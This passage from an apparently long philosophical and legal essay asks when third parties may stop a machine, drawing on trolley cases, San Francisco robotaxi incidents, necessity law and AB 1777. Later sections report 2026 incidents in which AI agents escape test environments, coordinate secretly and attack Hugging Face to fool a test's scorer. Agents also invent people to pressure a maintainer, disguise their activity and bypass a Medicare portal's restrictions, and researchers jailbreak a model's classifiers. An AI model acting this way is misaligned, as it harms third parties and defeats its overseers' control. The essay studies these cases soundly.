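If the passer-by pulls the lever, the five on the main line have the strongest complaint, because they were about to be saved and she prevented it. The German law on failing to help reflects the same idea, since it also punishes anyone who obstructs a rescuer. In the bridge case, Ferzan could answer that the five had no right to another person's body. That answer doesn't work here, because the five would be saved by a switch and a stretch of track, which the railway owns and is using for their benefit.

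The railway can complain that the passer-by interfered with its property, but this complaint is much weaker. Walen calls the things that are a bystander's to use her "toolkit". A trolley company's switch normally isn't in it, but if five people need her to use the switch and this would do the company little harm, their claims make it hers to use for that purpose. By the same reasoning, if the main line were empty and a faulty control system were sending the trolley at the trapped man, his need would entitle the passer-by to pull the lever, even if the railway objected.

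Users of the railway also have a complaint, based on an argument of Thomson's that Kamm discusses. Before anyone knows who will be standing where, diverting the trolley is in everybody's interest. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people has a five in six chance of surviving if the system diverts the trolley and a one in six chance if it doesn't. Users have reason to want a reliable system, and a stranger who blocks it makes it less reliable for all of them.

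The users' complaint counts more against the passer-by than against the man on the side track. One might object that the man also benefited from the rule until today, so perhaps he may not resist it now either. But Kamm says that his permission to send the trolley back must have some other basis, since allowing it wouldn't maximise everyone's chance of survival. Working on a railway that has such a system also isn't the same as agreeing to die when it operates.

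It is much less certain that the system itself could ever have a complaint. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of soon being conscious or having morally significant agency, and that developers should prepare for this. Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots and determine their goals, and that treating robots as persons leads people to misplace responsibility. Semler's conclusion that the AI systems she examined lack mental states also counts against their having a complaint. Even if Long and Sebo are right about some future system, that system wouldn't necessarily have a claim to turn the trolley, since a person at the switch has no such claim merely because she wants to turn it. A system with interests might have a serious complaint about being destroyed,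 but it would have little to complain about if it were paused briefly and without damage when a life was at stake.

### Three reasons why a stop can be wrong

The trolley case makes it easy to confuse three objections to stopping a machine: that the harm it is doing is justified, that someone has a right against the interference, and that stopping it would do more harm than it prevented.

The spiteful letter shows that the second objection can apply without the others. The letter prevents no greater evil, and the stranger hurts nobody by cutting off the system, but she still wrongs the man who was writing the letter. He could remove the objection by giving her permission, but the man at the side track's switch couldn't give permission on behalf of the five.

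The third objection can also apply on its own. Imagine that a faulty control system is diverting a trolley towards the trapped man while the main line is empty. Nothing justifies his death, and nobody has a right to have the trolley diverted. But the only way to stop the system is to cut its power, which would also raise the barriers at a busy level crossing and let a train hit a bus. The passer-by should leave the power on. If there were also a lever that blocked only this switch and left the barriers down, she should pull it.

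When the harm is justified, a safer lever makes no difference to whether the passer-by should pull it. In the original case, her lever already works instantly and damages nothing, but pulling it would still send the trolley into the five. Her answer could change if she had another way to save them or learned that the main line was empty.

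## A driverless car at a fire: strangers who stop a machine by force

In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters were fighting a fire on Hayes Street when a driverless taxi drove into the area and approached the hoses on the ground. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The firefighters had no stop button or lever to halt it without damaging it. They tried to keep it off the hoses and succeeded only when they shattered one of its front windows. The city reported the incident to state regulators four days later, in the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023).

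The fire department's report was one of 55 on driverless cars that Mission Local (2023) published that August. It dates the incident to 22 January, a day later than the city's letter. A firefighter shouted at the car twice and banged on its hood before smashing the window. Cruise said the car had tried to pull over and had already stopped, an account Templeton (2023) examined in *San Francisco Fire Dept. Decided They Should Smash The Window*.

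Six months later, a group called Safe Street Rebel found a gentler way to stop the same cars, by putting a traffic cone on the hood. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group opposed the expansion of Cruise and its rival Waymo, and had posted a video showing that the cone disables the car. On the night of 8 July, a reporter for Mission Local (2023) went out with four members, who stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street and later a second Cruise. On their best night that week they stopped about ten. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) also records that activists immobilized cars with cones in 2023.

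### A broken window and a traffic cone

Firefighters on Hayes Street could have been hurt within seconds. Driving over a hose in use can seriously injure the people holding it, and California law forbids it. A Cruise car had driven over one at another fire in June 2022, according to SFMTA.

The protesters objected to the whole fleet, and the cars on Steiner Street weren't about to hurt anyone in particular. *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (Curry, 2023) quotes a member who said that residents had never consented to being used as guinea pigs. That complaint is about a risk spread across a city and over years, and stopping one car for ten minutes barely reduces it, except through publicity.

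The firefighters had already tried shouting. Calling the company would probably have taken too long. Three days later and a few blocks away, another Cruise stopped on top of a fire hose, and the crew needed several minutes to reach an operator through the car's intercom and several more to get the car moved. In May, a Waymo attendant told a firefighter that he couldn't move the car himself. A cone might have worked on Hayes Street, if anyone there had known about the method and had one. On 28 July, after the protests had made the method famous, a fire crew put a cone on a Cruise that had come dangerously close to their truck. The company asked them to remove the cone so that it could move the car remotely, and they refused until a person came to drive the car away.

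The protesters had gentler options and more time. The California Public Utilities Commission was due to vote within days on whether the companies could expand, and the city was already urging the commission not to allow it.

The protesters also had no official role, while the firefighters were in charge of an emergency scene. The firefighters weren't quite bystanders, since the car endangered them too. But the protesters did less damage than the firefighters, who broke a window, because placing cones broke nothing.

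When protesters used cones to stop driverless cars, other people in the street bore the consequences. Between late May and the end of December 2022, the city received 92 reports of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in traffic, 88 per cent of them on streets with public transport. SFMTA warned that a halted car can make other drivers brake hard or swerve into bike lanes and crosswalks. In one incident, five stopped Cruise cars held up a bus with 45 riders for at least 13 minutes. The agency disliked robotaxis in the road at least as much as the protesters did, but it publicly refused to endorse anything that would disable more of them.

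Safe Street Rebel tried to limit this harm by avoiding bus stops, intersections and cars with passengers. But the cars' windows were dark, and one night a woman inside a Waymo swore at members as they tried to put a cone on it. After that, they agreed to call out "clear" when they were sure a car was empty. People who stop a machine on purpose have time to make rules like these, but they can still get the facts wrong.

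A stopped car can also do harm at a fire. Many of the fire department's reports are about cars that didn't move. On 14 July, a Cruise car was blocking the spot where a truck needed to raise its ladder at a burning apartment building full of people. In August, a Waymo stopped between a fire engine and a burning car, and the crew had to walk around it with a charged hose. Breaking a window wouldn't have helped in either case.

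### Damaging someone else's property

*Necessity* is the legal defence that best fits the firefighters. It lets a person use or damage another's property to prevent a greater harm. Two American cases about boats in storms show how it works.

In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm came up, and he tied his boat to Putnam's private dock. Putnam's servant untied it, the storm drove it ashore, and the family was injured. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring, so Ploof could sue Putnam for casting him off. Necessity therefore excuses the person in danger and also limits what the owner may do to keep him away. If a Cruise employee had been in the car on Hayes Street, he would have had no right to fight off the firefighter.

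In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because he had deliberately saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. If the ropes had snapped and the storm had driven the ship into the dock, he would have owed nothing. A dissenting judge thought that a dock owner who takes in ships accepts the risk of storm damage.

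Together, the cases seem to imply that the firefighters could break the window but that somebody owed Cruise the price of it. But the car was the source of the danger, whereas neither dock was a danger to anyone. German civil law distinguishes these situations. Section 904 of the civil code lets the owner of an uninvolved thing claim compensation for damage to it. Section 228 permits damage to the thing that threatens harm if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger, and the person who did it has to pay only if he was to blame for the danger. A broken car window is minor compared with a serious injury, and the firefighters hadn't brought the car there.

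American law reaches the same result under a different rule, by which people who act for the public usually owe no compensation. In the leading case, *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up in December 1849 to stop a fire from spreading. Its owner, Surocco, sued for the belongings he could have saved given time, and the California Supreme Court refused him compensation. The decision seems hard on Surocco, who lost his property for his neighbours' benefit, but it would be much less hard on Cruise, whose own car had driven into the fire scene.

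If Cruise was right that the car had already stopped, breaking the window may have been unnecessary. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, protects a person who reasonably *believes* that the damage is necessary. A firefighter standing next to a car that had not responded to two shouts had little reason to assume it would stay still. A stopped driverless car can start again, as happened in October 2023 after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet.

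The necessity defence doesn't cover the protesters. It generally requires an imminent harm, no reasonable lawful alternative, and damage smaller than the harm avoided. Nobody was in the path of the coned cars, and the vote was days away. American courts have been unreceptive to the defence in political protests. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court denied it to people who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could always try to persuade Congress. The coning was more direct, since it stopped the machines the protesters objected to, but a company team could have each car running again about ten minutes later.

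The same reasoning applies to people who aren't in uniform. If a protester had seen a robotaxi rolling towards a fire hose and put a cone on it to stop it, the defence of necessity would have covered her too.

The protesters might say that they were practising civil disobedience, which doesn't need the excuse of an emergency. On John Rawls's account, people who practise it must break the law openly and accept the legal consequences, to show that they respect the legal system as a whole. But Safe Street Rebel's members gave interviews only anonymously, according to KQED, because it was unclear whether coning was legal. Waymo called coning vandalism. California's Vehicle Code forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent, though resting a cone on a hood may not count as tampering.

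The protesters put traffic cones on both Cruise and Waymo cars. Cruise lost its permit after the October accident and never got its driverless service back, but Waymo was still carrying passengers in 2026, so later events didn't vindicate the protesters. What they knew in July also didn't show that any particular car needed stopping.

### Should only the owner be able to interrupt?

One way to prevent coning is a rule that only a system's owner may interrupt it. The nearest published proposal is *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Undark by Adam Schiavi, a bioethicist and intensive-care doctor. He wants every AI agent to have a publicly named human owner who authorises what it may do, answers for the results, and has an "absolute right" to pause or disable it. Schiavi doesn't say that only the owner may do this, but his reasoning can be extended that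 way. If one person will answer for what a system does, it seems fair to let that person decide when it stops.

The owner also usually knows the system best. A stranger may not know that a car is carrying a passenger, or that an agent is halfway through a task that will do damage if left unfinished. A switch that anyone can use is also available to pranksters, thieves, and people who disapprove of the machine.

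If only Cruise had the right to stop its car on Hayes Street, though, the firefighters would have had to let it run over the hose while they tried to reach the company. A machine's owner is often somewhere else when it goes wrong, and may lose money whenever it stops, while the harm falls on strangers. A victim's claim to be rescued doesn't depend on who owns the machine hurting him, so the owner can't cancel that claim by reserving the right to stop it. Perez recommends a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at every site where someone could halt it, so that stopping it doesn't depend on the owner alone.

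Schiavi's word "absolute" also causes a problem at the other extreme. If the railway that owned the control system switched it off as it was about to divert the trolley, the five people on the main line could rightly complain. An owner may need no one's permission to stop a system that serves only the owner, but other people can come to depend on a machine.

### Ten people who can each stop it

The best argument for a narrow power comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. They describe situations in which several people can each do something that affects everyone, without the others' agreement. Even if they all mean well, it will happen more often than it should, because it depends on the person who is keenest on it, who is often the most mistaken about its merits. They compare this to the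 winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose ten people can each stop a harmless system, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as dangerous. The chance that all ten leave it alone is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one stops it by mistake is about 40 per cent. With fifty people, that chance rises to about 92 per cent. To reduce the risk for ten people to 5 per cent, each would have to be wrong only about once in 200 times.

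But giving more people the power to stop a system also makes it more likely that somebody will stop a dangerous one. The table compares four ways of sharing the power, assuming that each person recognises a real danger 60 per cent of the time.

| Who can stop the system | Chance of stopping a harmless one | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One person only | 5% | 60% |
| Any one of ten | 40% | over 99.9% |
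| Any two of ten who agree | 9% | 99.8% |
| Any six of ten who agree | about 3 in a million | 63% |

The two-person rule does very well, while the owner-only rule misses two dangers in five. These figures depend on people judging independently, which they rarely do. If ten people see the same misleading thing, they will tend to make the same mistake, so a second opinion will help much less.

The curse describes the protesters better than the firefighters. Thousands of San Franciscans could have put a cone on a robotaxi, and in a large city somebody will think a new machine is dangerous whether or not it is. Four members of one group agreed, but this is weak evidence of danger because they had come together over that shared opinion.

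Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should give weight to what the others think. They describe several ways to follow it. People can share their evidence and discuss the decision first. If they can't talk, each can discount her own judgment in light of the fact that nobody else has acted. They can also defer to the decision of the group or an institution, even when they still think it is wrong.

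The protesters could have deferred to a group by leaving the question to the commission, which approved Cruise's expansion in August. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, one collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet. Deferring to a group can avoid one person's mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the group is right.

Discussion takes too long in an emergency, such as when a car is coming at a firefighter's hose. Discounting one's own judgment may be worse, because other people's inaction is poor evidence when they are all watching one another, as the students in the smoke-filled waiting room were. Someone at Davis station who deferred to others in this way would have noticed that a dozen people had passed McCluskey without pressing the button, and might have concluded that pressing it was a mistake.

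Deferring to an institution can still work if it has decided beforehand who is in charge. People at a fire don't have to vote on what to do, because they already accept that the fire crew decides. The harder problem for San Francisco's crews was that their authority over the street didn't let them control the car.

### What emergency crews may now do

California has since tried to give emergency officials a way to control driverless cars. Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) announced on 27 September that the governor had signed his bill, AB 1777, which the legislature had passed in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. Its main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. *California § 38751* (Counsel Stack, 2024) requires each manufacturer to keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Every car must also have a two-way voice link so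 that an official beside it can reach a remote operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

The power to *move* the car addresses the fire department's main complaint. If a car has an override that lets someone on the spot move it, firefighters and police must have access to it and training in how to use it. Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which marks an area that driverless cars must avoid. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or keep out.

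The California Department of Motor Vehicles wrote these powers into its own rules, which it announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before that, the department's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a company's permit, so it rarely imposed one. Now it can restrict a fleet's size, or where and when the fleet operates. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, although the California State Assembly noted that the notice carries no specified penalty.

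A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had shown why a phone line might not be enough. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive. The 30-second rule forbids such delays, but the company still needs enough staff to answer when its whole fleet stops at once. If a car has no override, the official on the scene decides that it must stop, but someone at the company has to stop it. When the car is five seconds from a hose, an answer in 30 seconds is too late, and a firefighter may still have to break the window.

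A newer California law, SB 1246, will require companies to have technicians who can go to the scene and to warn local governments when a whole system fails. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported that companies will face penalties if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in July by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance in *SB 1246* (2026), would have required either a manual override in every car or a way for remote staff to put the car in neutral.

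Federal regulators have done more warning than rule-making. In a letter of 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. It asked them to make fixing this a priority and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to address serious safety problems.

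AB 1777 gives its powers to emergency officials, including dispatchers, police and firefighters, but not to ordinary residents. A neighbour who sees a robotaxi moving slowly towards an unattended hose can call 911, and the dispatcher can call the company. If there isn't time, she can put a cone on the hood and rely on the defence of necessity.

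## The attack on Hugging Face: stopping a system without knowing whose it is

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. Hugging Face knew much less about the agents than the firefighters on Hayes Street knew about the car in front of them, which they could tell belonged to Cruise. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had shut the agents out but didn't know which model they ran on or who had started them.

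Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym, and had removed some of their usual safeguards for this purpose. The agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed test environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Nobody at Hugging Face could have guessed this, and knowing it would have made little difference, since the agents were copying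 private code and data whatever their purpose.

Hugging Face was the victim of this attack, so it wasn't a third party with respect to its own systems. But it also looked after other people's data, and other companies could have been attacked next. For those people and companies, it was more like a rider at Davis station, who could help somebody else. It could defend its own systems, warn others, or act against the source.

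### What each company knew

The table combines the two companies' statements with the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | — | Investigates an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
| 5–7 July | — | Finds that agents have taken over an internal service, takes it offline, and resumes cyber tests on the 7th |
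| 11–13 July | Agents break in over a weekend; the company cuts them off on Monday | Doesn't know that its agents are attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without knowing its source | — |
| 17 July | — | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced some of the credentials OpenAI found | Investigates a new alert, stops ExploitGym, and finds the link |
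| 21 July | — | Announces that its own models carried out the attack |
| 23–29 July | — | Shuts down the family of models behind most of the attack |

On 17 July, the company that could have switched off the agents was talking to Hugging Face, but only to ask questions as a possible victim. It discovered its connection to the attack three days later, while following up a problem in its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account on another company's service, where the agents had been storing files, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also found that account in its own investigation.

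### What the defence stopped

Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, and rebuilt the affected machines. It plainly had the right to do this without finding out whose agents they were, because the intrusion prevented no greater harm, its operator had no claim to use Hugging Face's servers, and shutting the agents out endangered nobody. Hugging Face also owed this defence to its customers, for much the same reason that the MBTA owed its passengers more than their fellow riders did.

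OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its infrastructure. That seems right, although the attack had already weakened. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

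This didn't stop the agents, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. On 19 July, agents took over more of OpenAI's research network, and others, running on a different model, regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every model in the family. It then found one more version and stopped it on 29 July, sixteen days after Hugging Face had closed its systems to the agents. This was the kind of partial stop Perez warns about.

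Later that month, a software maintainer stopped an agent in the same limited way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August that agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a publicly shared software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

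This refusal is even easier to justify than Hugging Face's defence, since nobody is entitled to have a maintainer accept their code. The maintainer needed to know only that the code was bad, not whether an AI system had written it or who was running that system. If the maintainer had given in out of weariness, the people who installed the software would also have had grounds to complain.

But the refusal didn't stop the agent, which edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI's own staff stopped it on 28 July, when they noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin had been narrow, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

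### When to warn other people

In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It had reported the attack to the police, and it promised to contact anyone whose data the agents had reached.

The common law's exceptions for special relationships can create a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he was going to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with such a patient creates a duty to take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which may mean warning her. Hugging Face had no relationship with the agents, but it had one with its users, who had trusted it with their data.

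The moral duty is wider, because a warning is usually so easy to give. The duty of rescue requires a warning when the people in danger probably don't know about it and could act if told. The person giving the warning needn't know who is behind the danger, but she does need to give enough detail for people to act on. They could do little if told only that an unknown AI system was attacking somebody somewhere. Hugging Face could tell its users exactly what to do.

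There can be good reasons to wait until the attacker is out and the facts are reasonably clear before announcing an attack. An earlier announcement may show the attacker what the defenders have noticed, and people who hear too many false alarms stop listening. Hugging Face took three days, which is hard to criticise, though a user whose data was at risk could reasonably have asked for a private message sooner.

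When nobody knows who operates a system, a public warning may also reach the operator. OpenAI learned of the attack from such a warning but didn't recognise its own agents. Because Hugging Face had already described the attack, though, when the credentials turned up the two companies could quickly see that they might be investigating the same one.

### Going after the source

Suppose Hugging Face's engineers had known on 12 July which server the attack was coming from and how to disable it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter other people's computers without authorisation or deliberately damage them. It has an exception for law enforcement agencies but none for victims who hit back, and neither does Britain's Computer Misuse Act have one for victims. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given some victims a defence to prosecution,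 but neither passed. An executive order of June 2026 makes retaliation riskier still if the victim uses AI, for example by sending its own agents after the attackers. As Perez notes, the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally.

The US Department of Justice advises victims not to strike back, partly because attackers often work through machines that belong to other victims. OpenAI's agents did this too. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a later account by Hugging Face, in which the agents first reached a launching point through other parties' infrastructure. OpenAI counted four accounts that its agents had entered on four outside services, and the agents had used one as a relay. They also launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a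 cloud computing company, had put online. If Hugging Face had disabled that application, it would have harmed another victim and left the agents free to look for another relay.

Even a careful company with a judge's permission can harm innocent people. In 2014, Microsoft got a court order to take control of internet domains belonging to a small firm called No-IP, because criminals were using some of them to direct infected computers. A technical error also cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers. Microsoft later accepted that the firm had not knowingly been involved.

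Hugging Face had a weaker case of necessity for breaking the Modal customer's application than the firefighters had for breaking the Cruise car's window, though the application and the car were dangerous in much the same way. The firefighters had tried other ways of protecting the hose, whereas Hugging Face could protect itself by closing its own systems. The firefighters could also see what they were breaking, while an engineer looking at a distant server can't tell who else depends on it.

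The philosopher Kenneth Himma made a related argument about companies that trace or counter-attack hackers through innocent people's machines. He argued that a person may act on a moral principle only if she has adequate reason to believe its conditions are met. A victim may be right that damaging one innocent person's computer is permissible to prevent a much greater harm, but lack good evidence that her counter-attack would prevent it.

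One argument for letting a victim stop an attack at its source is that the police seldom act within hours, and Hugging Face's defence left the agents running for days. If Hugging Face could have done this without endangering anyone else, the objections would have been mostly legal. But it would have had to break into a research network it knew nothing about. A victim can usually ask the owner of a relay, or the company that hosts it, to switch it off instead. They can do so lawfully, and they know better than the victim what else would stop working. AISI worked this way with GitHub to remove malicious material that AISI's agent had left on the platform.

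### Whether one can have a duty to stop an unknown system

As with the hiker on the mountain path, whether someone must end a danger doesn't depend on its source, so a rescuer needs to identify the source only if she can't act without knowing it. Hugging Face could revoke the right credentials without knowing whose agents had stolen them.

It is less clear whether Hugging Face could have had a duty to stop the agents altogether. In one sense it was able to, since somebody at OpenAI would have answered the phone on 12 July, and the right message might have ended the attack. But Hugging Face didn't know whom to call. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder made a similar point using a chess game against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion. Some sequence of moves would beat him, and a beginner is physically able to make each of them, but it doesn't follow that she can beat him or ought to.

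If that is right, Hugging Face had no duty to stop the agents at their source. It could still have had a duty to take steps that might make stopping them possible, such as preserving its records, going to the police and publishing what it had found. It did go to the police and publish its findings, and it used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Evidence about who is running a system can be ambiguous. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an internal OpenAI server. The name correctly pointed to OpenAI, but it wouldn't have proved that OpenAI was running the agents, because the server could have been another machine that an attacker had taken over.

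### The duty to find out

If ignorance always removed a duty, people could avoid their duties by not looking. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. If he is to blame for the injury, it is because he had earlier failed to read the journal.

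OpenAI had more chances than Hugging Face to find out what was happening. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the alert of 27 June, its staff learned that agents were leaving one another messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team still saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

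Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that began in July and used a weakness OpenAI hadn't yet found. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise in early July that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered, and this was probably the more serious failure. Nobody outside the company has checked this account, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover OpenAI's response.

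Sometimes a person can't find out because she lacks the equipment. In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the American coast sailed into a gale, and the barges sank. The tugs would have gone into harbour if they had received the radio forecasts, but neither had a working receiver, and few tug owners provided them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so important that common practice doesn't excuse leaving them out.

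The same reasoning supports a duty on companies that keep other people's data to be able to detect attacks on it. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring did catch the intrusion. But the attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that they hadn't always done so before. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one part of a machine cluster to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. A small firm can't be expected to watch its systems as closely as a large one, but what we can reasonably expect of it should also depend on how much other people have entrusted to it.

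Other companies' safeguards can make an attack harder to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. Similarly, the Washington transit authority's old policy of not publicising its stop buttons was a precaution against misuse that also hindered a rescuer. The AI providers have a stronger reason for caution, because helping an attacker can do far more harm than a prank stop. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against such filters, and it advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack. Providers can also approve trusted defenders for access in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the attack.

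### The duty to tell

Some victims never notice the intrusion. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test when it met access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It got past them and opened non-public files without any Australian official knowing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

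The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI found the incident in August, during a review begun partly because of the attack on Hugging Face (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*). It told the government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later.

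The riders at Davis station could see McCluskey for themselves, but in the Medicare case, neither the agency that ran the portal nor Australia's cyber security officials could act until OpenAI told them. OpenAI also had a stronger duty to warn than an onlooker would, because its own agent had created the danger.

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company can report what it suspects while it keeps checking, though some checking beforehand is reasonable because a false report would have sent officials looking for a breach that never happened. In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, before it had established that its agents were behind the attack. The Medicare incident was less urgent by August because the known access had happened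 two months earlier. But the weakness the agent used might still have been open to someone else, and investigators later had to check whether the agent had reached three other public bodies.

Albanese also objected that OpenAI had told the government by emailing a public mailbox for disclosures. The choice had some logic, since organisations set up such mailboxes for outsiders to report security problems. But a report needs to reach someone who can act on it, and a company that has heard nothing back about a breached government system ought to phone. The recipients have duties too. Services Australia, the agency responsible, reported the matter to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, five days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

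Data breach laws are a poor fit for the Medicare case. The European Union's data protection regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, and Australia has its own notification scheme. Both cover only personal information and put the duty on the organisation that holds it. The Medicare files appear to have contained no personal information, and the company that knew about the breach was the one whose agent had caused it. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone committed an offence and whether its laws are adequate for AI systems that can cause such breaches.

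## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline: a government as third party

Hugging Face was responding to an attack already under way. A month earlier, in June 2026, the United States government issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, though no one has shown that the model had hurt anybody. Officials feared that people would use it to break into computers. They had to decide whether that risk justified cutting off everyone who was using it for something else.

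### Eighteen days without Fable

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Mythos only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Fable came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Fable's classifiers diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

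Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials phoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Someone close to the company said that in the first call the officials gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). At 5:21 that afternoon a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't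 check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was sending Fable a greeting about once a minute to see when it would disappear, lost access at 9:59.

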